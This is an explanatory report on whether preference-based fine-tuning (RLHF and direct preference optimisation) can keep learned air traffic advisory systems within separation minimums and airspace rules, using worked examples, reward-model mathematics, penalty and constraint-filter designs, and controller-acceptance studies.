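# Can preference-based fine-tuning keep learned air traffic systems within regulations and airspace limits?

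## What rules must the system obey, and what does preference-based fine-tuning change?

In preference-based fine-tuning, people compare or score a machine-learning model's outputs, and further training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. Chatbot developers use it to make answers more helpful. The same method can train a model that gives advisories (suggested turns, climbs and speed changes) to air traffic controllers, pilots or drones. Controllers will ignore advisories they dislike, so developers have an obvious reason to train on their preferences.

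Aviation also has hard rules, which every action must follow regardless of what the operator prefers or what anyone might gain by breaking them. Aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, keep out of closed airspace and leave each controller's area at an agreed height. Whether preference-based fine-tuning can make a system follow these rules depends on what they require and on what the training changes in the model.

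### How en-route control works

En-route controllers look after aircraft between airports, mostly in the cruise. The airspace consists of sectors, which are blocks with sides, a floor and a ceiling, and each sector has its own controller or small team. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, divide the job into three duties. The controller accepts each flight at a set point and height and later hands it to the next sector. In between, the controller watches for aircraft whose paths will bring them too close together, and resolves those cases by instructing a change of heading, speed or flight level. (A flight level is a height in hundreds of feet on a standard pressure setting, so flight level 350 is roughly 35,000 feet.)

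As of January 2026, no system in operation anywhere automated the controller's decision-making, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Several of the researchers work at NATS, the main British air traffic provider. Controllers' current tools predict flight paths and flag likely conflicts, but do not propose what to do about them. ARGOS, a prototype from the European organisation Eurocontrol, came closest to being an exception, but it relies on heuristics rather than recent machine learning and had not entered service.

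Later developments have come close to this line without crossing it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took its SMART tool nationwide on 10 November 2026, according to iAfrica's *FAA’s New AI Air Traffic Tool Faces Scrutiny After US Ground Stop*. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) explains that SMART recommends routes and schedules to traffic managers, while controllers still separate the aircraft. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has gone further in simulation, with a "digital controller" that carries out selected tasks itself and agrees with a human colleague on who does what. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports DLR's own finding that the mixed teams handled up to 25% more traffic than the sector's defined maximum.

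### The limits that bind an advisory

The best-known limit is the separation minimum, the smallest distance allowed between aircraft. NATS teaches new trainees a single pair of minimums, 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Meeting either one is enough, so one aircraft may cross directly over another if it is at least 1,000 feet higher.

The full rule has many more branches. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of its order for American controllers, requires 5 miles en route below flight level 600 and 10 miles from there up. It allows 3 miles in designated areas near a reliable radar, up to flight level 230. Aircraft following a very large one may need more because of wake turbulence, and a standard formation flight needs an extra mile. The FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* requires 1,000 feet of vertical separation up to flight level 410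 and 2,000 feet above it. Aircraft that do not qualify for the 1,000-foot minimum need 2,000 feet from flight level 290 up. Li and colleagues, at a Chinese aviation university, use a horizontal minimum of 10 kilometres. A program that checks advisories therefore needs the right minimum for each pair of aircraft, given their altitude and radar coverage.

A controller may not let an aircraft enter a neighbouring sector's airspace without notice. Under the FAA order, aircraft below flight level 600 must also stay at least 2.5 miles inside the boundary without coordination when both sectors use radar separation. If both controllers follow this rule, their aircraft stay at least 5 miles apart. The margin doubles to 5 miles when the neighbouring sector works without radar.

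Closed and restricted areas work similarly, but whether the limit applies can change from hour to hour, so the same turn can be lawful at one time and unlawful at another even if every aircraft is in the same place. The FAA's *Section 3. Special Use, ATC-Assigned Airspace, and Stationary ALTRVs* normally requires controllers to keep other traffic 3 miles from the edge of an active area, or at least 500 feet above or below it (1,000 feet when above flight level 290). This doesn't apply if the body using the area has given permission or handed the airspace back. For some areas that exist for security reasons, aircraft only need to stay outside the edge.

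Controllers in neighbouring sectors agree on where a flight will cross between them and its exit level, and the receiving controller plans around that agreement. Carvell and colleagues tested two prototype agents on exercises from the NATS college's basic course. In the first round, a rules-based agent named Hawk left three aircraft off their agreed exit levels, and one of the misses was large enough to involve two other sectors above. The second agent, an optimiser named Falcon, got full marks for meeting exit levels. Carvell and colleagues attribute this to its design, which made the exit conditions a constraint in the problem it solved.

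Finally, right-of-way rules bind pilots first, and matter most where no controller is separating traffic. The UK CAA's *SERA.3210 Right-of-way* requires two aircraft meeting head-on to each turn right. When two aircraft converge at about the same level, the one with the other on its right gives way, and it should not pass in front, above or below unless well clear. The American rule, in the eCFR's *§ 91.113 Right-of-way rules*, is much the same and gives no numerical value for "well clear". It also requires pilots to watch for other aircraft whenever the weather permits, even when flying under instrument rules. The eCFR's *§ 107.37 Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules* requires small drones to yield to all other aircraft.

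### Conflict, loss of separation and near mid-air collision

Conflict, loss of separation and near mid-air collision are different things, but experiments in this field often report one as though it stood for the others. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) distinguishes them. A conflict is a prediction that aircraft will breach the separation minimum within some look-ahead time if they carry on as they are. A loss of separation is the breach itself. A near mid-air collision is far worse, and the paper sets its threshold at 500 feet, about one sixtieth of 5 nautical miles.

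Definitions of that last boundary vary. The FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* also uses 500 feet, but it includes any case in which a pilot or crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. Li and colleagues use 200 metres (about 650 feet) at the same flight level. These differences alone prevent direct comparison of rates from different experiments.

Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they can go from 5 nautical miles apart to within 500 feet of each other in about 20 seconds.

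Controllers therefore aim for something stricter than the minimum. NATS teaches ensured separation, which means spacing that would still hold if the controller gave no further instruction and the flight varied within expected limits, for instance because the wind changed or the pilot was slow to respond. Neither Hawk nor Falcon lost separation in the exercises the assessor described, so counting losses alone would have shown no problem with either agent. The assessor still failed both on safety, noting six occasions on which Hawk had not ensured separation and several for Falcon. When Hawk was reassessed in August 2025, it passed on controlling, planning and coordination but failed on safety again.

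The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, describes three layers of protection: strategic conflict management, separation provision and, last, collision avoidance. An advisory to a controller belongs to the first two. In airliners, an onboard system known as TCAS or ACAS handles collision avoidance by detecting nearby aircraft and telling the pilot to climb or descend. It normally acts only after the controller and the warning systems on the ground have failed (FAA, 2022). EUROCONTROL (2022) calls it a last-resort safety net and says that a poor pilot response would seriously reduce its benefit.

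The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires the pilot to follow the onboard collision avoidance system even when it conflicts with an instruction from the ground, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller must not try to alter the flight path until the pilot reports being clear. This protects the people on board from a bad advisory from the ground, but it does not make that advisory compliant, because separation has usually fallen below the minimum by the time the onboard system acts.

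### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning starts with a base model, a network that has some general ability from a long first round of training. For a language model, that round consists of predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Given a written description of the traffic, such a model may or may not produce a sensible instruction. It assigns each possible output y a probability π(y|x), where x is the situation, and every later stage of training shifts those probabilities.

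Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Engineers collect situations together with a correct answer for each, such as the instruction an experienced controller gave at that moment, and train the model to reproduce the answers. Training minimises −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives the recorded answer y in situation x. The model learns to imitate the recorded answers but learns little about how bad the alternatives were, because a turn 5 degrees wider than the recorded one and a turn into the path of another aircraft both count simply as different from the right answer.

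Comparisons can supply some of that missing information, as in this invented encounter. Two airliners are level at flight level 350, both flying at 450 knots. One flies east and is 32 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross. The other flies north and is 30 miles from that point, approaching from the first aircraft's right. In still air, if neither turns, they will be in conflict, because their closest point of approach (the smallest distance between them) will be 1.4 miles, about four minutes from now.

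The model offers two advisories for the eastbound flight, which is also the one that would have to give way under the right-of-way rules:

- Turn right 10 degrees, for a closest approach of 5.2 miles.
- Turn right 20 degrees, for a closest approach of 9.0 miles.

Both turns take the aircraft behind the northbound flight, and both should meet the 5-mile minimum. A controller picks the 10-degree turn because it keeps the aircraft closer to its route. The situation, the two advisories and the controller's choice are added to the training set as one record.

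The classic method feeds many such records into a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an output. It gives each advisory a score r, and a standard formula turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(10° preferred to 20°) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁₀ − r₂₀)))

The predicted chance of choosing the smaller turn is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when its score is higher by 1. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made, so this record raises r₁₀ and lowers r₂₀. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged.

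In the reinforcement learning step, the original model proposes advisories, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point so that it does not drift into strange outputs that happen to score well. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A larger β makes the penalty stronger.

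The exact best solution to this objective multiplies each old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the model used to suggest the 10-degree turn 30% of the time, the 20-degree turn 60% of the time and something else otherwise. If the reward model scores the 10-degree turn at 1 and everything else at 0, and β is 1, the 10-degree turn rises from 30% to 54% and the 20-degree turn falls from 60% to 40%.

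Direct preference optimisation reaches for the same result without a separate reward model. The trick is to read the solution backwards. If the best model has the form just described, then the reward of any advisory equals β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, plus a term that is the same for every advisory in that situation. In a comparison the shared term cancels. The method can therefore put those ratios into the choice formula in place of the scores, and train the model directly on the records by minimising

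−log σ( β · [ log(π(10°)/π₀(10°)) − log(π(20°)/π₀(20°)) ] )

where π₀ is the model before this stage and σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as before. For the record in the example, training makes the 10-degree turn more likely relative to the 20-degree turn than it was at the start. The practical difference is that the basic version works through a fixed set of comparisons, whereas reinforcement learning keeps generating new advisories and scoring them, including ones that no controller ever looked at.

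If the pilot begins the turn 30 seconds late, the aircraft pass 4.8 miles apart with the 10-degree turn, which is a loss of separation, and 8.1 miles apart with the 20-degree turn. The controller chose the 10-degree turn, which does not ensure separation, and training made that advisory more common. Neither method's formula includes distance, so the 5-mile rule can influence training only through people's choices. A controller who always rejected thin margins would have supplied the opposite label.

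Instructors also differ in how they grade the same runs. At least seven NATS college instructors independently graded each of 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by the agents. Carvell and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.59 between the instructors' scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is far above chance, and they regard it as strong agreement, but the scores would still contain a fair amount of contradiction if used as training data.

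In much learned conflict resolution, engineers write the reward themselves instead of deriving it from people's preferences. Aziz and Wei reward an aircraft for flying near its desired speed when no conflict is in sight, penalise it more heavily as a predicted loss of separation draws closer, and apply a penalty of 100 for a near mid-air collision. Li and colleagues first state separation and the sector boundary as constraints, then relax both into penalties for training so that the model can explore more freely. They keep only the aircraft's performance limits and the permitted flight levels as fixed bounds. Rewards like these at least include a penalty for breaching the separation minimum. Preference-based fine-tuning replaces the engineers' formula with a summary of people's choices.

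### Acceptability and compliance

An advisory can be acceptable without being compliant, and vice versa. Acceptability is how readily an operator agrees with the advisory and uses it, while compliance is whether it meets the applicable regulations and airspace limits.

| | Compliant | Not compliant |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable to the controller** | A 20-degree turn that passes 9 miles behind crossing traffic and leaves time to reach the agreed exit level | A shortcut that saves several minutes but passes 2 miles from an active restricted area where the rule requires 3 |
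| **Not acceptable to the controller** | A descent of 10,000 feet to avoid a crossing flight, where 2,000 feet would have done | A climb through the level of another aircraft 3 miles away |

The top-left and bottom-right cells cause little difficulty because preference and rule match. In the bottom-left cell, the descent breaks no limit, but it burns fuel and makes work for everyone, and a controller will reject it. Preference training is most useful here because it can teach a model to stop making lawful but unwanted suggestions.

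The shortcut in the top-right cell is the problem case because a busy controller may well choose it, particularly if the display does not show that the area is active. The shortcut then counts as the preferred option in the comparison data, and training will make similar shortcuts more frequent unless another part of the system, such as a constraint layer that checks each proposal against the rules, stops them before they reach the controller.

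## Can a learned preference express a rule that must never be broken?

The shortcut past the restricted area enters the training data because a controller picked it. Even if raters knew the rules and reliably preferred lawful advisories to forbidden ones, the trained model would still represent the rule only as a difference between two scores. A larger difference makes the forbidden advisory rarer, but comparisons measure large differences poorly.

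### From choices to scores

The formula that turned two scores into a predicted choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from the 1950s and is mathematically equivalent to the Elo ratings of chess. For any two advisories a and b, it gives

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b)) = σ(r_a − r_b)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to fit a reward model, which is to find the scores that minimise the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the records. Only differences between scores affect this average, so no particular score means "forbidden". One advisory can only be worse than another by some amount, and no finite amount corresponds to "never" because the logistic function σ reaches 1 only at infinity.

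### What the optimum leaves behind

In symbols, with π₀ as the reference model that training starts from, the exact optimum of the reinforcement learning step is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. For any candidate model q, some rearranging shows that

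average reward of q − β · KL(q‖π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(q‖π*)

Training maximises the left side. On the right, only the last term depends on q. A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the only maximum is at q = π*.

The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so a forbidden advisory keeps some probability at the optimum whenever the reference model gave it any. This applies to any advisory a language model could write, because language models normally give every possible next word some probability. If the reference model gave the advisory exactly zero probability, the optimum does too, but then the prohibition came from the reference model rather than from the preferences.

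In a hypothetical example with β = 1, the reference model picks a forbidden advisory 2% of the time. All the lawful advisories score the same, and the forbidden one scores 5 less. The odds of forbidden to lawful start at 2 to 98 and shrink by a factor of exp(5), about 148, so the forbidden share falls to about 0.014%. At 1,000 advisories a day, that is roughly one every seven days. A controller might catch it, but the model must never propose it at all.

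| Reward gap | Forbidden share of advisories | At 1,000 advisories a day | How often a rater would pick the forbidden one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20 a day | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 0.28% | about 3 a day | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 0.014% | one in 7 days | 1 in 150 |
| 8 | 0.0007% | one in 5 months | 1 in 3,000 |
| 12.2 | 0.00001% | one in 27 years | 1 in 200,000 |

The bottom row is a rate of one in ten million, at which a hundred such systems would together produce a forbidden advisory about every hundred days. With β = 1, the final odds of a forbidden advisory are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds that a rater picks it. If the reference model starts at 2%, the data would have to show that raters pick the forbidden option only about once in 200,000 comparisons to reach one in ten million.

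### Why ordinary comparisons do not pin down a large gap

Suppose a team collects 1,000 comparisons between a lawful and a forbidden advisory, and raters choose the lawful one every time. When an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n, so the team can conclude with 95% confidence that raters pick the forbidden advisory at most 0.3% of the time. That supports a gap of 5.8. Supporting a gap of 12.2 would take about 610,000 comparisons, with raters choosing the lawful advisory in all of them. At ten seconds per comparison, one person would need about 1,700 hours to test this one kind of choice.

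The trouble is that σ is nearly flat at large gaps. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the error in a reward is roughly the error in the choice probability divided by the slope of σ. At a gap of 2 the slope is about 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the choice probability produces an error of about 0.1 in the gap. At a gap of 12.2, the same precision requires knowing the choice probability to within about one in two million.

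Raters also make mistakes. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on the method, assumes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because human error does not fall to zero however large the gap in reward. Half of those random answers would favor the forbidden advisory, so it would win 5% of comparisons even if every rater thought it outrageous. A plain Bradley–Terry model fitted to that 5% share gives a gap of 2.9, which in the worked example leaves about one forbidden advisory a day.

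Allowing for the slips removes this bias but not the noise. With a 5% slip rate, the forbidden advisory would win about 5% of comparisons whether the gap was 8 or 12.2, and the two shares would differ by only 0.03 percentage points. Telling them apart would take around two million comparisons, even for a team that knew the slip rate exactly. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites human error rates of 12% to 37% from an earlier preference-learning study. Controllers would presumably do much better on a blatant breach, but the plain model could recover the gap of 12.2 only if they slipped less than once in 200,000 comparisons.

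Unanimous records cause a different problem. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the best-fitting reward gap between the two options is then infinite, so the trained model gives the losing option zero probability whatever the value of β. A hard rule requires zero probability, but a small sample can also be unanimous by chance, and the records alone do not distinguish the two cases. If four raters in five prefer one lawful turn to another, three comparisons will all favour that turn about half the time, and the fitted model then never issues the other turn, although a fifth of raters prefer it.

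Developers avoid infinite scores by regularising, which means penalising large scores or stopping early. The regulariser then largely determines the size of the gap. With 100 unanimous comparisons and a penalty of λ/2 times the square of the gap added to the total loss, the best-fitting gap is 3.4 when λ = 1 and 7.2 when λ = 0.01. In the worked example, those gaps produce one forbidden advisory in 1,400 and one in 68,000 respectively, from identical labels. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a more principled version, which keeps predicted preferences away from certainty and restrains the gap as they approach it. This is sensible protection against overconfidence, but it makes a gap of 12 harder to reach.

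Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to regularise, so Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect it to overfit more. However, the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive weights each record by σ(−gap), where the gap is the one that the model already implies, so a record's influence shrinks as its gap grows. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and about one in 200,000 at 12.2. With steps of constant size, getting from 0 to 12.2 on one record takes over a thousand times as long as getting from 0 to 5. In practice, then, the final gap may depend more on when the engineers stopped training than on how bad the raters thought the advisory was.

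### Always taking the top-ranked action

The worked example draws advisories at random from the model's probabilities. A system could instead generate several advisories and output the one with the highest score.

If the ranking is right, this works very well. Five independent proposals from the reference model are all forbidden about three times in a billion, and in every other case a correct ranking picks a lawful one. Any gap above zero is enough. Lowering β has a similar effect, since a gap of 1.22 at β = 0.1 does the same as a gap of 12.2 at β = 1. The objection about measuring large gaps therefore applies to sampling the final action, and a developer can avoid it by choosing the top-ranked proposal instead.

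Always taking the top-ranked action makes compliance depend entirely on the ranking. Suppose the reward model scores a forbidden advisory above every lawful one in one encounter out of 10,000. In such encounters, keeping the best of five proposals yields the forbidden advisory about 10% of the time, and keeping the best of 100 yields it 87% of the time, because a larger set is more likely to include it. A system that always takes the top-ranked action issues it every time. At 1,000 advisories a day, that is one forbidden advisory every ten days, slightly less often than the weekly rate from sampling at a gap of 5. The failure is at least repeatable, which helps testers who come across the encounter.

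*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared using a learned reward to pick the best of N answers with using it to reweight a pool of 8,192 sampled answers by the exponential formula above. The results of both methods followed the same scaling pattern, which suggests that changing how a system uses its scores to choose answers does not make up for limits in the scores themselves.

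A reward model's good average accuracy gives only limited reassurance that an air traffic system will stay within regulations and airspace limits. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy that does badly, mainly because optimisation shifts the policy towards cases that the data hardly covered. The paper also proves that a sufficiently low expected error rules this out, but a team would need to know how low is sufficient and measure the error on the traffic its system will meet.

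### Adding a very large penalty

Engineers could bypass the raters and subtract a large number from the reward whenever an advisory breaks a rule. In the formula, this lowers the probability of a forbidden advisory further than any realistic number of labels could. With β = 1, a penalty of 100 lowers that probability from 2% to below 10⁻⁴⁵, which is so close to zero that the difference doesn't matter.

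The formula assumes that the breach is certain, but in traffic it usually isn't, because winds change and pilots turn late. Suppose an advisory earns 1 unit more than the safe alternative but has some probability p of causing a breach. With a penalty of 100, the figure Aziz and Wei used for a near mid-air collision, the riskier advisory has the higher average reward whenever p is below 1%. Any finite penalty has a break-even probability like this. Raising the penalty to ten million lowers it to one in ten million, but few useful advisories carry so little risk, and the model may learn to prefer enormous detours.

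*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example in which no penalty weight produces the right answer. The task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and 90 degrees while keeping sin(x) no higher than 0.5, and the answer is 30 degrees. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x) instead. For any c below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0 degrees, which is needlessly cautious. No value of c gives 30 degrees. The example applies to penalties on the limited quantity itself, and the paper exempts classical methods that penalise only the excess over the limit.

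The point about accountability seems equally relevant to penalties and written constraints. Halving a penalty relaxes the rule but looks like routine tuning, whereas changing 5 miles to 4 in a written constraint is visible to anyone who reads it.

Some methods adjust the penalty during training, raising it while the model breaks the limit and lowering it when the model is well within it. In one of Ramirez and colleagues' tests, on a simple classifier, this met the target over a wide range of settings, while none of the fixed penalties they tried met it. Agnihotri (2025) reports in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that penalty methods, whether fixed or adjusted, often satisfy constraints weakly or oscillate. The standard formulation also limits a long-run average cost, whereas a hard rule applies to each action. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that even a constraint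 that holds on all the training data may fail on new data.

A penalty also requires a program that can tell when an advisory breaks a rule. If the program is reliable enough for training, engineers can run it in operation too, checking each advisory before it reaches the controller. This check applies to every new encounter, while the penalty is applied only to encounters that came up in training. The penalty is still useful because a model trained with it will propose fewer advisories that the program has to reject.

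### Collecting more labels near the limit

Comparisons are most informative when the two options are close in reward, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also recommends comparing such options. A team could therefore measure a large gap, such as 12.2, by finding intermediate advisories that divide it into six steps of about 2, collecting 1,000 comparisons for each step and adding the results. The total would have a standard error of about 0.24 and would require 6,000 comparisons instead of 610,000.

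Chen and colleagues apply a related idea during training. Their method periodically updates the model that supplies the second answer in each comparison, so that the two answers stay closely matched as the main model improves. They prove that the number of comparisons the method needs grows polynomially with the range of rewards, whereas in earlier guarantees it grew exponentially. This largely answers the claim that preference data can never handle large differences in reward.

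It was built for a different goal, though, and the proof concerns the average shortfall in reward compared with the best possible model. A forbidden advisory that scores 5 less and appears once in every 7,300 advisories adds only 0.0007 to that average, so a model can be excellent by this measure and still break the rule every week.

Measuring the gap between acceptable and forbidden advisories in stages also requires advisories that lie between the two, and raters whose preferences add up across the stages, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Discomfort with thin spacing probably adds up this way, but legal limits don't. If a rule requires aircraft to stay 3 miles from an active restricted area, a shortcut that passes 3.1 miles away is lawful and one that passes 2.9 miles away is not. The two look almost the same to a rater, who may choose between them nearly at random. Collecting more labels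 near the limit shows where raters begin to object, which may not be at 3 miles. If the display shows the exact distance and the team tells raters to follow the rule, the labels will be correct, but the raters are then manually doing a check that takes one line of code.

The labels cover only the traffic situations that someone chose to show the labellers. Ten restricted areas, each active or inactive, give 1,024 combinations even before counting the possible aircraft positions. More labels will reduce errors in familiar encounters and in similar ones. How much they help in unfamiliar encounters depends on how the network generalises, which the labels don't determine.

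### Putting the rules ahead of the preferences

Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose separating the two jobs. They are writing about AI assistants, with privacy and deception as their main examples, but legality and severe safety risk are on their list too, and the structure carries over easily. The system first finds the feasible set, meaning the actions that satisfy every rule in force at that moment:

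F(x) = { y : C_j(x, y) = 1 for every rule j that applies in situation x }

Here C_j is 1 if the action meets rule j and 0 if it does not. The system then picks the most preferred action in F(x).

In the worked example, the forbidden 2% drops to zero before any score is applied. The size and sign of the score gap no longer matter, because F(x) excludes forbidden advisories regardless of how raters feel about them. Preferences still determine the choice between lawful advisories, such as a 10-degree and a 20-degree turn, where the gaps are small enough for ordinary comparisons to measure.

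The main argument for this order is that some gains should not compensate for some losses. Under a weighted sum, enough saved minutes can outweigh an incursion into closed airspace, even though the rule allows no such trade.

Zhou and colleagues also give a short proof that a score can fail when it leaves out context. Suppose two encounters differ only in whether a restricted area is active, and the score is built from minutes saved, fuel and controller preference. All three are the same in both encounters, so the score ranks the shortcut the same way in both and must be wrong in one. Changing the weights cannot fix this, though they acknowledge that adding the area's status to the inputs can. Someone then has to work out when each rule applies, which is a good part of the work of writing the filter.

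They still accept a single score if it ranks actions much as people would, leads to breaches of active constraints no more often than a stated rate, and holds up under stress tests. This test is fair, but demanding for air traffic systems. Showing a breach rate below one in ten million takes about 30 million advisories without a breach, or 82 years at 1,000 a day. Simulation would be far quicker, but it would establish the rate only for the traffic the simulator generates.

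A filter can put safety first without keeping every aircraft on the ground, which is a common worry about strict priority. If safety always came first and there were no threshold, no saving could justify the slightest extra risk. A 5-mile filter gives no credit for distance beyond 5 miles, so preferences decide among the options that pass. The threshold is blunt, however, and the 10-degree turn from the earlier encounter passes it even though the aircraft lose separation if the pilot turns late. To catch this, the filter has to test the late turn as well, which means writing ensured separation into the rule.

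The rules also need to be ranked. An aircraft may have to enter closed airspace to avoid a collision, and if both prohibitions rank equally, no action is allowed. Pilots must already follow the onboard collision avoidance system even against a controller's instruction, so it seems reasonable to rank avoiding an imminent collision above respecting an airspace boundary. When no action is allowed, Zhou and colleagues would have the system ask, refuse or escalate to a person. The aircraft keep moving in the meantime, so issuing no advisory must be checked against the rules like any other option.

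Filters make mistakes too. Zhou and colleagues warn that broad constraints will block harmless actions, that narrow ones will miss dangerous cases, and that whatever decides which rules apply may fail in new situations. A filter using a wrong wind forecast or an out-of-date list of active areas will consistently pass unlawful advisories. Engineers can then check whether the boundary, activation time or predicted path was wrong and correct it for every later encounter, whereas a reward score that is too high gives them much less information about the cause.

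## Do the actions that operators accept also comply with the rules?

If controllers reliably accepted lawful advisories and rejected all others, their choices would reflect the rules and a separate filter would be unnecessary. The most detailed evidence on what controllers accept comes from two European research projects, MUFASA and MAHALO. Both tested strategic conformance, which is the match between a system's way of solving a problem and the operator's own. Neither was designed to offer advisories that broke the separation minimum, so they can't show how often a controller would accept one. They do show that acceptance depends heavily on things the rules don't mention, such as how busy the sector is and how much space the controller likes to leave between aircraft.

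### Controllers judging their own solutions

Earlier projects tried to write programs that resolve conflicts as a controller would, but could never guarantee that the programs' solutions would match the controller's. MUFASA avoided this problem by using recordings instead of a program. Westin's 2017 thesis, *Strategic Conformance*, gives the fullest account and includes an edited version of the original 2014 paper by Hilburn, Westin and Borst.

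Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. The researchers rotated the scenarios and renamed the entry and exit points so that nobody would recognise them. In the fourth week, the same controllers saw what they believed were automated advisories for the same conflicts. Half of these were the controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest were different solutions by a colleague. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. In the debriefing, they said they had not recognised their own work.

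They accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded about a second faster to their own. The match clearly helped, but the controllers still rejected 64 of the 256 replays of themselves. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a project page, gives 61, but only the thesis figure fits the thesis's total of 337 acceptances out of 512.)

The controllers rejected about a third of the advisories, but compliance probably had little to do with it, since every advisory was a workable solution. The researchers had told the controllers that each one would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. The display also coloured the headings that would lead to a loss of separation, and all aircraft flew at one level in still air.

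Traffic affected acceptance almost as much as authorship did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in the busier scenarios and 57.0% in the quieter ones. Westin suggests that time pressure kept them from fully evaluating the advisories. If so, a developer who collects acceptances from live operation will get the most approvals when controllers are checking least, and human approval will be a weaker safeguard.

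### Why a controller might reject the same solution later

The 25% figure may overstate how often controllers contradicted themselves. A controller may have learned a better solution between the two sessions, or may dislike advice from any source. The replays may also have been less exact than the thesis chapter implies. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a follow-up that Westin, Borst and Hilburn presented in December 2015, describes the original advisories as a mixture of exact copies and averages of a controller's repeated solutions. Some of the 64 rejected advisories may therefore not have matched any solution the controller had given.

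The follow-up tested some of these explanations on 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Five experienced controllers received advisories labelled as coming from either a colleague or automation. They accepted 19 of 20, which left almost no variation to analyse. Two participants agreed that they had accepted advisories they disagreed with, and one commented that there had been no reason to distrust the suggestions.

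That comment is a reason for caution in using acceptance as a training label. The researchers had again promised that every advisory would work, so a controller could accept one without checking it. Acceptance was therefore as much evidence that the controller trusted the promise as that they preferred the turn.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether controllers would also accept a bad advisory. Westin and colleagues cite an experiment in which one group of undergraduates mostly agreed with a diagnostic aid although it was wrong 20% of the time. Westin and colleagues also cite a study by Wickens and others of a conflict alert with a false alarm rate of 45%. Controllers checked the alerts against the raw traffic data, and safety did not suffer. So professional habits of checking matter, though controllers may be less likely to double-check a plausible turn advisory than a false alarm.

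### How consistent controllers are

Westin also reexamined the solutions that controllers had produced by hand. Each of the 16 Shannon controllers had solved disguised versions of the same four conflicts four times. Westin counted a controller as consistent on a conflict if at least three of the four solutions followed the same pattern.

How consistent the controllers appear depends on how finely their solutions are described. In the first conflict, all but one were consistent about which aircraft should pass ahead, and those controllers all chose the same one. In the fourth, all 16 were consistent and agreed. But the same controllers look inconsistent when the description also includes which aircraft to instruct, whether to change heading or speed, and in which direction. At that level of detail, the first conflict produced 20 different solutions in 64 attempts, and the second produced 32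 in 63. Only one of the 16 controllers was consistent in the second conflict.

A developer therefore has to decide what a preference record should store. If it stores the exact instruction, much of the recorded detail will be variation that the controller may not care about. Storing only which aircraft passes ahead would make the labels more consistent but omit the size of the turn, which can matter a great deal, as the worked example of the 10-degree and 20-degree turns showed.

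The 14 Swedish controllers faced a deliberately symmetrical conflict, with two aircraft flying at the same speed and due to meet at right angles. All five experienced controllers were consistent about what to do with the aircraft they instructed first. Four turned it behind the other aircraft, and one turned it in front. Only six of the trainees were consistent, and they split evenly between the two approaches. Experts can therefore be individually consistent and still disagree with each other, much as college instructors do when they grade control agents.

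Controllers' stated solutions also differed from their actions. When asked afterwards how they would solve this conflict, four of the 14 said they would turn the westbound aircraft behind the northbound one, and none proposed turning the northbound aircraft behind the westbound one. Yet that had been the most common single-instruction solution in the simulator. Training a model on questionnaire answers would therefore have steered it towards a different turn than training it on logged actions.

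This conflict also allows a rough comparison with a written rule, the right-of-way convention. Under that convention, the northbound aircraft would give way because the other aircraft was on its right. In 9 of the experienced controllers' 20 solutions, the northbound aircraft passed ahead instead. This was lawful, because a controller separating the aircraft may choose either order, but a model trained on those choices would not learn the convention.

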